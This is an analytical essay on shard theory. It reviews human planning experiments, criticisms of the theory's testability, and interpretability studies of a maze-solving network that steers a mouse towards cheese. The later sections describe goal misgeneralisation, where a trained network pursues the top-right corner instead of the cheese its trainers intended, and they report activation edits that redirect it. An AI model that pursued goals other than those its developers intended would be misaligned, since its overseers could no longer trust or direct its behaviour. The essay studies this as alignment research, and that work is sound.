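A route with no large losses keeps its full value of 60 and wins easily. But the players also tended to plan towards the first big gain, which would have favoured the same route because it earned more up to that point. We therefore cannot tell from this one choice how much of the effect came from pruning.

These results fit Pope and Turner's account of planning better than the idea that an agent compares complete plans. People extended plans piece by piece, gave up on unpromising fragments, and reused pieces that had worked before. This mixture of partial search and greedy steps also resembles the greedy heuristic search in Pope and Turner's footnote. Yet the players' division of the task reduced planning effort by nearly as much as any division could have, which suggests something more organised than a collection of habits. Daniel and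 colleagues point out, however, that the 140-point move was an obvious place to divide the task, and ask whether people would do as well without such a landmark.

Later work suggests that people often do divide tasks sensibly. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023) treats the choice of subgoals as a balance between getting a good result and limiting the thought required. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* reports that people choosing between two equally long paths through a maze preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between the maze's natural regions. A planner could learn to divide tasks this way whether one evaluator judged the pieces or many shards did.

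Other evidence better fits the idea that people compare complete plans. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews a task in which people chose a path through a tree of items they had already ranked. Their choices fit a model in which whole paths competed, each gathering support until one reached a threshold. That task was smaller, and people may well compare whole plans when there are few enough of them.

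### A veto or a cutoff

These players did not have a veto in the strict sense, although dropping a plan at the sight of a large loss looks like one. They accepted large losses in short plans, and their average probability of stopping was well below 1. Even when the search stopped, the plan remained an option with the loss counted against it, so a player with nothing better available would still take it. A defender of vetoes could say that the relevant shard was active only some of the time. That would fit the numbers, but so would many other explanations.

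A single evaluator with a cutoff also produces pruning. In Byrnes's model, the thought of losing 70 pence has a negative value, so the brain may drop it before thinking of the gain that follows. The models in the 2012 study work similarly. Huys and colleagues interpret pruning as an interaction between two systems, but apart from the attraction to familiar boxes, their equations contain one running total and a chance of stopping.

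The single evaluator's behavior might even be sensible. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) describes a planner that looks further ahead only where doing so is likely to improve its decision. For branches it leaves unexplored, it uses values stored from past experience. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, such a planner reproduces several results from the pruning game, including the effect of large rewards and losses on which branches people explore. Two other findings are harder for it to explain. Huys and colleagues' model did not improve when they let stored values stand in for the unexplored branches. People also did not look past the loss more often in the groups where doing so was beneficial, as a planner that weighed the benefits of thinking should have.

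Increasing the gain that follows the loss could rule out a veto but not confirm one. If the evaluator stops at the loss with probability 0.6, a loss of 70 followed by a gain of G is worth −70 + 0.4G, which is positive once G exceeds 175. But an evaluator that always stopped at the loss would never consider G, so its choices would look exactly like those produced by a veto.

A better experiment would put the good and bad consequences into the same step, so that the player has to consider them together. Suppose one evaluator stops whenever a step's total value falls below −50 pence, while separate shards veto any step that costs more than 50 pence in money or does more than 50 pence worth of harm in some other way. Researchers could first find out what each participant would pay for a chocolate bar or to avoid an unpleasant noise. The two arrangements then make opposite predictions:

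| Next step in the plan | Total value | One evaluator with a cutoff | Separate vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 70p | −70 | Stops | Stop |
| Lose 70p, gain chocolate worth 70p | 0 | Continues | Stop |
| Lose 35p, hear a noise worth −35p | −70 | Stops | Continue |

Another test could train people to use "lose 70, then win 140" as a single unit until it became automatic. If they evaluate the whole unit with one value, they would rate it at +70 and keep using it in longer plans. A shard that vetoes large losses should still bid against the unit, as long as people still consider the loss when planning.

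Huys and colleagues averaged over the chance of stopping to make the calculation manageable, so their model cannot distinguish a player who stops looking ahead 60 per cent of the time from one who always looks ahead but gives later events 40 per cent of their weight. Brain recordings could show which is happening. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe how magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, could follow people as they imagine a plan step by step, with each step taking about 800 milliseconds. If people prune rather than give later events less weight, signs of the later steps should often be missing after a large loss.

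None of these experiments would distinguish a single evaluator from many shards that simply add their bids, because both produce the same total. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to weaken one shard and leave the rest alone. Giving participants chocolate until they tire of it would not be enough, since Byrnes also expects the state of the body to change a thought's value. The researcher would have to intervene on the circuits directly, which is much easier in an artificial network than in a person.

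## The criticism that the account is too vague to test

A researcher has to find a shard before weakening it and leaving the others alone, and Pope and Turner gave no procedure for finding one. In December 2022, Lawrence Chan complained more broadly that he could find no specific claims about what form bids take, how the planner works, how much weight each shard has or how the bids combine into an action. He was also unsure how he would identify a shard in a neural network, or even in himself.

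Chan was sympathetic to the theory, praised its ambition, and did not think it was empty. He wrote that shard theory is more general than the model of an agent that maximises one utility function, because shards need not behave rationally, but also narrower, because every value has to come from past reinforcement. Still, the theory leaves out enough that someone could know every shard an agent has and be unable to say what the agent will do.

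### One set of bids, several choices

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rule for combining bids. Someone with a free evening can go to a concert alone, eat out with friends or watch a film at home with a flatmate. Three shards bid on these plans:

| Plan | Fun | Friendship | Thrift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concert | +8 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| Restaurant | +4 | +5 | −3 | 6 |
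| Film at home | +2 | +1 | +1 | 4 |

Pope and Turner describe shards bidding for and against plans, but they do not say how the bids combine. The first three rules below are simple possibilities, and the last two follow suggestions by readers of the theory:

| Rule | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Take the plan with the highest total | Restaurant |
| Take the plan with the strongest single bid | Concert |
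| Treat any bid of −3 or lower as a veto, then take the highest total | Film |
| Add the bids, then choose a plan at random, favouring high totals | Restaurant 87%, film 12%, concert 2% |
| Choose a shard at random, favouring strong ones, and do what it favours | Concert 95%, restaurant 5%, film under 1% |

Leon Lang, who took part in a training programme for alignment researchers, describes a version of the theory for neural networks that adds the bids for each plan and then chooses a plan at random. The probabilities come from the same formula as in Chan's toy model, so the person chooses the restaurant with probability e⁶ / (e² + e⁶ + e⁴) ≈ 0.87. Chan applied the formula to shards instead of plans. If each shard's strength is its highest bid, the person acts on the fun shard and goes to the concert with probability e⁸ / (e⁸ + e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.95.

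Whichever plan the person chooses, a shard theorist can find a rule that selects it. Testing the account would require agreement on both a rule and a scale for the bids. Halving every bid would leave the plans in the same order, but under Lang's rule the person would choose the restaurant 67 per cent of the time instead of 87.

The boundaries between shards can matter just as much. Suppose a theorist counts fun and friendship as a single enjoyment shard, which bids +6 for the concert, +9 for the restaurant and +3 for the film. The totals are the same as before, but the strongest single bid is now for the restaurant. So nobody can test the strongest-bid rule without first deciding where one shard ends and another begins.

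These problems make the theory hard but not impossible to test. Over 20 evenings, Lang's rule predicts about 17 visits to the restaurant and Chan's predicts about one. A researcher could compare them by specifying the shards, bids and rules before observing the choices. But the researcher would currently have to supply all of these, so a failed prediction might only show that they were poorly chosen.

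### Whether there is anything new to test

It may also be hard to say which results would favour shard theory over its rivals. Fabien Roger compared Pope and Turner's account to AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One part of AlphaGo chooses moves, and another, called the value head, estimates how good a position is. Shard theory seems to replace the value head with a collection of shards. Roger did not think this led to any new predictions, because a value head is a neural network, and neural networks often learn to respond differently in different contexts.

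A reviewer of Pope and Turner's central essay on LessWrong thought most of the theory was at least approximately true, but almost none of the true part was original. Much of it had already appeared in work on minds made of many parts and research on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its inputs. The reviewer found most of the new claims confused, including the claim that genes cannot directly specify human values. The new vocabulary also made it harder for alignment researchers to find the earlier work, and for people who knew that work to contribute.

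The review is brief and does not match individual claims to earlier sources. A theory can also be correct without being original. But if several theories predict that people's choices depend on context, evidence of this cannot favour shard theory over the others.

Lang preferred to judge the theory's claims one at a time. He avoided reading Chan's summary so that his own would be independent. He began with claims that do not mention shards, and tentatively agreed, for example, that people learn most of their complex values during their lives. He also accepted the definition of a shard, but wrote that "definitions do not constitute theorems" and thought that for artificial agents this one was too broad to produce predictions that could fail.

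Lang was undecided about three further claims: that shards are inactive most of the time and mostly do not interfere with each other, that they use a world model to pursue coherent plans together, and that reflection may merge them into a single utility function. Judging these separately seems right, because evidence for one part of the theory can easily appear to support the rest. For instance, an agent that fails to pursue reward might have many shards, or it might have one goal that training instilled by mistake.

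Richard Ngo thought the theory mostly restated a common assumption among machine learning researchers that neural networks are just sets of heuristics. Turner replied that he takes this assumption to mean a collection of shallow statistical rules, whereas he believes that shards interlock and build on one another until they make up an intelligent agent. If he is right, researchers should find shards that feed into one another and into planning. A network whose heuristics worked only independently would be evidence against his view.

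### Sunflowers and unknown histories

Pope and Turner anticipated the charge that shard theory could explain anything. They consider the made-up claim that sunflowers make people timid, look for past rewards that might have produced a sunflower-timidity shard, find none, and conclude that no such shard exists. They take this to show that the theory constrains what people should expect to see.

One reader came up with an explanation anyway. Sunflowers might remind people of nature and of places far from school or work, and a shard that makes people timid around nature might then respond to sunflowers. This explanation is poor because it doesn't say why pleasant associations would make anyone timid. The reader also raised the more serious problem that the theory can explain almost any behaviour if a shard can respond to anything that resembles its original trigger. If a shard can't do this,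 the theory seems to leave out people's general ability to think. A theorist who adds this ability must work out which behaviour comes from shards and which comes from thinking.

Turner made a similar argument using Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. He suggested that an authoritative man in a lab coat activates shards for deference, because rewards strengthened those shards in similar situations. He said a shard theorist would be surprised if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas.

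The example would surprise everyone else too, so it does little to distinguish shard theory from its rivals. Pope and Turner also admitted that they could not have predicted what proportion of Milgram's volunteers would obey. Elsewhere, Turner wrote that the theory rules out few values or actions, and that this is how it should be because people's values vary so much.

The theory mainly limits which values can follow from which histories of reward, so it is useful when the history is known. Nobody has recorded people's past rewards, so a theorist can only guess at them from a person's present values, and that guess cannot then count as evidence for the theory. The sunflower example is therefore not enough to answer the criticism when the theory is applied to people.

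One reader proposed a test that needs only a rough idea of a person's history. People who grew up with adults who kept their promises should be more willing to wait for a larger payment. But a positive result would also fit an agent with a fixed utility function, which would take the smaller payment now if it had learned that people often break their promises.

Learning may also affect many situations at once. *Shard Theory – Is It True for Humans?* (2024), an essay that compares shard theory with psychology and neuroscience, argues that the theory does not address top-down influences, which may make the brain's learning of values less local. If a change in someone's beliefs can alter their response to a whole class of situations, even a complete record of their rewards in each situation would not be enough to predict what they value.

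Some cases count against the theory, so it cannot fit everything. One reader pointed out that pregnancy hormones change a mother's brain so that she immediately cares for her young, although she has never done so before. A defender conceded that a version of shard theory based only on predictive and reinforcement learning "loses points" for this case and for the salt-deprived rats. Another reader asked how simple reward circuits could produce romantic jealousy. The reply began "I don't know" and then suggested culture or painful experiences of ending up alone. These concessions are better evidence against the charge of vagueness than the sunflowers are, but they weaken the theory.

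Artificial networks are easier to test, because experimenters can record every reward. But two networks with the same training may still turn out differently. Chan gave the example of four small networks trained on the same arithmetic problems from different random starting points. The networks represent numbers using waves, and three of them relied on four main frequencies while the fourth relied on three. He also cited research in which copies of the language model BERT generalised differently after training with different random seeds and orders of examples. An experimenter would therefore need to train many copies to separate the effects of reward from those of chance.

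### Attempts to attach numbers

*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* begins with the complaint that there is no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts. It imagines an agent that moves between rooms and has two shards. One, called Fatman, likes doughnuts, and the other, Littleboy, likes being thin. The agent's surroundings determine how much bidding power each shard has:

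| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in this room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in this room | 1 | 10 |
| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

The essay does not specify whether these numbers should be added or multiplied when several contexts apply. With one doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman has either 10 + 5 = 15 or 10 × 5 = 50, and outbids Littleboy in both cases. If two neighbouring rooms contain doughnuts and the agent's own room has a mirror, the choice changes the winner. Adding gives Fatman 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and Littleboy 1 + 1 + 10 = 12, so Littleboy wins. Multiplying gives Fatman 25 and Littleboy 10, so Fatman wins.

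An experimenter could put a trained agent in this position and see which way it goes. But the result would be hard to interpret if a second doughnut counts for less than the first, which is likely according to the essay.

The essay also suggests how to train such an agent. Eating a doughnut would earn 1 point immediately but lose 10 several steps later, and avoiding a room with a doughnut might earn half a point. After fitting the bidding table to the agent's behaviour, researchers could look inside the network for activity that is highest in situations where a shard should have the most power. The essay only proposes this experiment, which would be useful because the researchers would know the agent's whole history of reward.

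In the comments, a reader asked what prevents someone from explaining any behaviour as a shard's bid. The reader suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably farsighted, or to maximise expected utility in the standard way, and the reply was "Basically, yes." That assumption would make the framework easier to test, but Pope and Turner say that most shards are not like this, so an experiment based on it could fail without refuting their theory.

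Lang's version for neural networks is closer to being measurable, since it treats bids as contributions to the probabilities of actions. But the last layer of most policy networks already adds up contributions, so finding a sum there would not be evidence of shards. Researchers would need to show that separate groups of computations make these contributions in different contexts, and that removing one group leaves the others working.

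### Why Turner turned to experiments

Turner stopped working on the theory partly because of burnout, but he also had other reasons. Some people told him that everyone already knew his ideas, or that they had come up with the same ideas long ago, though he thought these people hadn't understood him. He also felt he was failing to convey many of his intuitions. And he came to see further theory as less important when he had not yet confirmed that real systems develop several shards for different situations. He believes he later found evidence of such shards in a maze-solving network.

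David Udell argued in an early overview that researchers could immediately test some of the theory's confident predictions in existing reinforcement learning agents, and some less confident ones in language models. These tests took more than watching an agent's behaviour, partly because the most interesting predictions are about how a network works inside.

"Definitive confirmation of shard theory" is an April Fools' joke that Turner published on his website as TurnTrout, and it contains no real results. He announces that the language model GPT-NeoX-20B has exactly 46 shards, but these are the pieces of a large model file, which programmers also call shards, and they have nothing to do with values. He uses the joke to make a serious criticism of himself and others for arguing at length about theories without looking for ways to test them.

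### Observations for and against the account

For people, Turner thought the theory would fail if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, and would explain much less if evolution had built most human values as separate modules. Artificial agents allow more direct tests, provided that researchers state their predictions in advance:

| Test | Would count for the account | Would count against it |
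|---|---|---|
| Reward an agent for different goals in different situations, then disable parts of its network | Disabling one part removes one goal and leaves the other | No part affects one goal without affecting the other equally |
| Fit bids and a combination rule to some of the agent's choices, then predict the rest | The predictions beat those of an equally complex fixed utility function | The predictions are no better, or the rule needs a separate entry for every situation |
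| Give many copies the same rewards in different orders | The order changes their values in the predicted way | The order has no effect, or chance differences hide it |
| Examine a network while it plans | Separate circuits support or oppose unfinished plans | The network evaluates only complete plans, or one evaluator judges every fragment |
| Look for strong preferences with no related reward in training | Such preferences are rare | They are common and specific |

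## The maze-solving network: a direct test of contextual values

In early 2023, Turner and a small team looked for shards in a network that steers a mouse through mazes towards cheese. Other researchers had trained the network and recorded exactly what earned it reward. The team could also alter the network's internal activity and see how the mouse's route changed.

Turner, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published the first results in a March blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*. Much the same team, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), published a paper with the same title in October.

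### How the mouse learned to find cheese

According to *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the idea for the task came from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in 2019. He wanted a setting where a network might learn to go to a place instead of to the object that usually lies there. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues built one. They trained a network on mazes with the cheese always in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a network keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something its trainers did not intend.

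Langosco and colleagues then trained 15 networks with varying cheese positions. For network n, they placed the cheese on a random free square in the top-right n × n squares of the maze. Turner's team mostly studied the network with n = 5. It has 3.5 million adjustable parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small pattern detectors to every part of an image. Its input is an image of the whole maze from above, and its output is a probability for each of five actions: moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. It has no memory of earlier moves.

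The mouse always started at the bottom left. The only reward was 10 for reaching the cheese, which also ended the episode. Training covered 100,000 mazes and 200 million moves, and by the end the mouse reached the cheese in nearly every training episode.

The 5 × 5 region makes this network more interesting than the first one because going to the corner was no longer enough. The mouse still had to find the cheese once it got there. But it never had to go after cheese far from the corner, so training left open what it would do when the cheese could be anywhere.

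### Predictions before the results

Before publishing, Turner, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, invited readers to forecast what the team had found. He promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive. One question offered three descriptions of the network's goals. It might have a single internal objective that it plans for, several goals that become active in different contexts, or something stranger than either. Four readers gave these probabilities:

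| Reader | One objective | Several contextual goals | Something stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | "depends on your definition" | 99% |
| B | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| C | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| D | 80% | 15% | 5% |

Readers A and D gave almost opposite answers, so the result was not obvious in advance. Reader A's answer also shows a weakness in the question, since someone who expects a strange mechanism may still call it a set of contextual goals.

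Another reader, who had already heard a little about the results, predicted that the mouse would head for the top right but turn aside for any cheese within about five squares. This reader expected straight-line distance to matter rather than walking distance. Before he saw how the network behaved in the new mazes, Turner predicted that the mouse would go to the top-right region and search for cheese more strongly once there.

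### When the mouse goes for the cheese

In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the top-right corner, so you can't tell from the mouse's route which of the two it is heading for. The team therefore studied mazes with a decision square, where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The mazes contain no loops, so there is only one direct route to each.

The mouse reached the cheese in 69.1 per cent of Turner and colleagues' first sample of mazes with a decision square. It did so in 71.4 per cent of a second sample of 5,239 runs, which left out mazes with cheese in the training region. In the other runs, the mouse sometimes went to neither the cheese nor the corner, and it often stopped short of the corner itself.

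The team then asked whether features of a maze could predict its choice. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total L into a probability:

probability of reaching the cheese = 1 / (1 + e^−L)

With four features, the regression predicted 83.3 per cent of outcomes correctly in mazes it had not been fitted to. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 69.1 per cent of the time.

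A reader, Dan Braun, warned that the weights could mislead because the features were related to one another. For example, cheese that is a long walk away is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between these two distances was 0.886. In such cases a regression can give a feature too much weight, or even the wrong sign. Peli Grietzer (2023), in *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, therefore checked whether each feature could predict the choice by itself, whether its weight kept the same sign as other features came and went, and how much accuracy the regression lost without it. Three of the four features passed at least some of these checks, and together they predicted 82.4 per cent of outcomes:

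| Feature | When it is larger, the mouse goes for the cheese | Accuracy without it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance from cheese to top-right corner | Less often | 75.9% | Strong |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | Less often | 81.9% | Strong |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to cheese | Less often | 81.7% | Weak |
| Straight-line distance from decision square to top-right corner | More often | Not in the final regression | Statistical artefact |

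The distance from the cheese to the corner has the largest effect. In one maze the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. Leaving out the number of steps to the cheese lowers accuracy only slightly in the table, but the team also tested its effect directly. When they redrew a maze to lengthen the walk while keeping the straight-line distances the same, the mouse became less likely to turn towards the cheese.

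The fourth feature had surprised the team from the start, because the mouse seemed to prefer the cheese more strongly when the corner was further from the decision square. By itself, the feature predicted worse than always guessing "cheese", and its weight changed sign when the other features were included.

### The prediction that held up least well

The weakly supported feature matters most for shard theory because Turner picked it out in advance, as the subject of the only behavioural experiment he proposed before the project began. He reasoned that a conventional reinforcement learner discounts a reward for each step needed to reach it, so cheese 20 steps away should be equally attractive whether it lies just behind a wall or on the far side of the maze. A shard instead responds to whatever was present when reward strengthened it. During the mouse's final approach in training, the cheese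 was usually close by in the image, so cheese that looks close should attract the mouse more.

The first analysis seemed to confirm this, and Turner and colleagues presented it as one of their main findings. But in another batch of 10,000 runs, Grietzer found that removing this feature did not reduce the regression's accuracy. Turner later said he would have given the finding less prominence.

The other networks also offer only partial support. Mini and colleagues repeated the regression for the 13 networks with n from 3 to 15, using about 550 mazes for each. The two well-supported features had the expected sign in all 13. Straight-line distance to the cheese had the expected sign in nine, a weight of zero in three and the opposite sign in one. The paper still describes the pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual closeness, which seems a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

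The effect of the cheese's distance from the corner is better evidence for the theory. In training, reward strengthened movement towards cheese only when the cheese was near the corner, and the mouse is now most likely to pursue cheese there. Shard theorists would say that cheese near the corner activates the cheese-shard more strongly. But many people outside shard theory would also expect a network to behave most as it did in training in situations most like training.

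Turner and colleagues had asked readers whether the network learned a single goal, and they concluded that it had not. Mini and colleagues describe it as pursuing several goals that depend on context. Turner and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and they acknowledged that they had mistakenly dismissed mazes where the mouse went to neither as exceptions. They came to think that the network probably has both goals but that these do not explain everything it does, so the readers who bet on something stranger were not entirely wrong.

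### Channels that follow the cheese

The team ran most of its experiments about halfway through the network, where its activity forms 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, so there are 32,768 numbers, or activations, in all. By moving the cheese and watching the grids change, the team found 11 channels that track its position. In channel 55, for instance, the numbers are positive where the cheese is and negative elsewhere. When Grietzer set every number in this channel to zero, the mouse became slightly less likely to seek cheese, and he noticed no other change in its behaviour.

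Mini and colleagues tested whether these channels carry anything besides the position of the cheese. They replaced the 11 channels' activity in one maze with activity recorded in another. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely move at a decision square 11 per cent of the time when the cheese was in the same place, and 40 per cent when it was elsewhere.

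The effect was weaker when averaged over every square in 30 mazes. The swap changed the probabilities of the mouse's actions by an average of 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent with it in a random place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Turner had expected a larger gap for the cheese channels. An average over the whole maze can hide large changes at a few important squares, but the cheese channels also seem to carry some other information.

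### Redirecting the mouse with one number

In one experiment, the team changed a single activation. They chose a point in the maze, set the corresponding activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and let the network finish its calculation as usual. The mouse often went to the chosen point and ignored the real cheese.

This worked well for points towards the top right and much less well elsewhere. The further a point lay from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner, the less likely the mouse was to go there, though it was still more likely than without the edit. Turner, who had not run the statistics, guessed that changing about 11 activations would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes half the time, but to the bottom right only about 14 per cent of the time. One reader had predicted, with 75 per cent confidence, that no easy edit would bring the mouse to either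 place even a third of the time. If Turner's guesses are correct, that prediction was wrong for the top left but held for the bottom right.

Mini and colleagues measured success by multiplying the probabilities of all the moves on the direct path to a target and taking the tth root, where t is the number of moves. This gives a typical probability per move, so they could compare paths of different lengths. In 13 × 13 mazes without cheese, the measure averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These are probabilities per move, not arrival rates. If every move on a ten-move path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move or pause only about 1.3 per cent of the time (0.647¹⁰ ≈ 0.013), though it might still arrive by a less direct route.

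Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the team had not found.

### Whether the edits change a goal or a belief

One reader asked why Turner and colleagues treated channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation. If the channel shows where the cheese is, editing it may only give the network a false belief about the cheese's position. The mouse would then go to the wrong place even though its motivation hadn't changed.

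Turner answered that any motivation must be made up of simpler operations that do not look like motivation by themselves. He uses "cheese-seeking motivation" for the whole circuit that draws the mouse to the cheese, including the part that locates it. Grietzer added that editing channel 88 works much like editing channel 55, but channel 42 seems to influence the mouse only in certain parts of the maze. He suggested that each channel might trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, which would make the channels something like subshards.

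The reader's description fits channel 55 better. In Pope and Turner's example, moving the positive number is like moving the pouch of juice in the baby's world model, so that the same juice-shard sends the baby somewhere else. The experiment shows that the network uses an internal record of the cheese's position to choose its moves, but an agent with one fixed utility function would do that too. Grietzer's point about channel 42 is more specific to shard theory, but Turner and colleagues admitted they did not yet know how the rest of the network uses any of these channels.

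The same doubt applies to the team's other main experiment, which made the mouse ignore the cheese. They recorded the network's activations at the starting square with cheese in the maze, recorded them again without it, and called the difference the "cheese vector". They then subtracted this vector at every later step:

new activations = current activations − (starting activations with cheese − starting activations without cheese)

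At the starting square, the current activations are the same as the starting activations with cheese, so the subtraction produces the activations of the maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, the subtraction might not produce a sensible result. But across 100 mazes, it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, and the mouse generally continued towards the top right. When the team added random numbers of similar size instead, the mouse's movements became somewhat incoherent.

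Grietzer suspected that the subtraction stops the network from detecting cheese in that place. This would explain why adding the vector has almost no effect, since the network can already detect the cheese. It would also explain why a cheese vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the first. In many mazes the mouse behaves just as if the cheese weren't there, but in a few it doesn't, so failure to detect the cheese is not the whole explanation.

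In a separate post, Turner described a "top-right vector" that draws the mouse to the corner. The team computed it by comparing a maze with a copy in which the mouse can reach a point further up on the right. Adding the vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go there.

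If the network has separate shards for cheese and for the corner, researchers should be able to disable either one and leave the other working. The team could suppress the pursuit of cheese and leave the mouse heading for the corner, but they could not suppress its attraction to the corner. Even the first result is ambiguous if the cheese vector works by hiding the cheese, because an agent that maximised a single score for cheese and corner would also head for the corner if it could see no cheese.

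### How far the influence of the cheese reaches

In September 2024, a participant in an alignment course run by BlueDot Impact published another study of the same network. The participant hypothesised that cheese affects the mouse's behaviour only when the cheese is nearby, and tested this in a 15 × 15 maze with no inner walls, so that the mouse could move in any direction.

With no cheese in the maze, the mouse clearly preferred the top right only near the edges and other corners. In the middle, its preferred direction looked arbitrary. This doesn't fit a simple goal of reaching the corner from anywhere, although the network's training included nothing like an open space. Adding cheese sharply changed the mouse's preferred direction near the cheese but hardly affected it further away.

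The author then trained probes, simple models that read a given piece of information from a network's activations. The author reasoned that if the cheese influences the mouse only when it is nearby, probes should detect the cheese easily in the early layers, which process the whole image. In later layers, closer to the decision, they should fail when the mouse is too far away for the cheese to matter. The author expected the probes' accuracy to drop suddenly at some layer, which might be where the network decides whether to pursue the cheese.

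There was no such drop. Given enough activations, the probes detected cheese perfectly in most layers, wherever the mouse was. At the first layer tested inside the network's main blocks, a probe needed more than 100 activations to do this accurately, but two layers later it needed only one. Even at the final layer, which determines the action probabilities, the probe was right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

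The author next measured how much adding cheese changed the activations when the mouse was at different distances from it along a diagonal. In the early layers, the change was about the same at every distance. In the later layers, it was largest when the mouse was next to the cheese and much smaller when the mouse was about four squares away diagonally. The effect was strongest in the layer just before the network's outputs.

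The author's hypothesis was therefore right about the mouse's behaviour but wrong about what the network represents, since the network does represent distant cheese, though this has little influence on the next move. This is compatible with shard theory, in which a world model can represent something without activating the shard that responds to it. But it counts against the simplest picture of a shard, as a switch that is either on or off. If a probe can usually detect from the final layer whether there is cheese in the maze, distant cheese probably has a small effect on the outputs, even if it rarely changes the mouse's move.

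The study does not show why the influence fades. In an open maze, a square four squares away diagonally is eight steps away on foot and about 5.7 squares away in a straight line. Because these two distances grow in proportion along a diagonal, the results do not help settle whether straight-line distance matters in its own right. The author also points out that the measurements show only correlations, and suggests editing the network's record of the distance to see whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

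*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later study by other researchers, extends the maze study to an agent with several targets. It reports that the network selects among them by spatial gating, in which strongly negative activations mark regions of interest and become much more positive as the agent collects things. In this network, the agent's progress so far is part of the context that determines where it goes next.

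### Could one reward function explain the mouse?

One reader objected that the results do not rule out an agent that behaves optimally for some reward function. That function would only have to match the real reward during training and differ from it elsewhere. The network would not have to contain an explicit representation of the function, as long as the mouse behaved consistently with it.

Turner agreed that someone can nearly always construct such a function afterwards, but he thought the important question was which theory predicted the behaviour beforehand. A function that matches the training reward could reward anything in mazes outside training, such as sitting in the bottom-left square. Most such functions would not send the mouse to either the cheese or the corner, so assuming that the network maximises one of them does little to predict its behaviour. Turner's forecast was more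 specific and largely correct.

He also argued that neither of the mouse's two apparent goals makes sense as the one goal that training selected. A mouse that only went to the 5 × 5 region would often have missed the cheese, so it would not have earned the most reward. A mouse that only cared about cheese would have earned the most reward, but it would also go to the cheese in the new mazes. This is a good argument against both simple goals, but it doesn't exclude a combined goal that values cheese more when it is near the corner, because a mouse with that goal could still have collected the cheese in every training maze.

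The effect of the distance from cheese to corner rules out the simplest utility function, in which cheese and corner each have a fixed value that shrinks with the number of steps. But Grietzer described another that might work. Suppose the mouse earns points every turn, more the closer it is to the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. Suppose it also discounts later points and does not know that reaching the cheese ends the game. It would lose little by fetching cheese near the corner, since it would earn points at a high rate on the way. Fetching cheese far from the corner would keep it away from the corner for many turns. Grietzer doubted that this function would predict the mouse's choices accurately, but thought it deserved a fair test.

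Showing that the mouse's priorities change as it moves through a single maze would rule out a fixed utility function more clearly. For example, it might turn towards the cheese at the decision square and then, a few steps later, reliably turn back towards the corner with nothing else changed. Grietzer suspected that the mouse does behave like this, but his regression covered only which way it went from the decision square and whether it reached the cheese. The network also chooses its moves at random according to their probabilities, so a single reversal could be chance. The team's diagrams of the mouse's preferred directions already show these probabilities at every square, so the team could compare them along the route.

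The evidence so far shows that the mouse's choices depend on context, but not that they are incoherent. Shards may still describe the network more simply than a complicated utility function. Grietzer found the shard description more natural because it relates the odd mixture of distances to the conditions in which the mouse earned its rewards.

### Broader training and stronger agents

Another reader thought the conflict between cheese and corner came from unusually narrow training. The reader expected that if the cheese had sometimes been in the bottom-right corner as well, the mouse would have learned simply to find the cheese. On this view, the mixture of goals is a minor curiosity that appears only when training leaves the task half learned.

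The other networks mostly support this. Those with n = 1 and n = 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region, while the one with n = 5 reached the cheese in about seven mazes out of ten. Turner indicated that the network with n = 15 reached it more than 95 per cent of the time, though he had found a few videos in which it didn't. Langosco and colleagues also found that performance improved as the training region grew, but that the network kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tested regions of up to 10 × 10 in a similar task and found that the agent learned a more general goal by itself when the region was larger.

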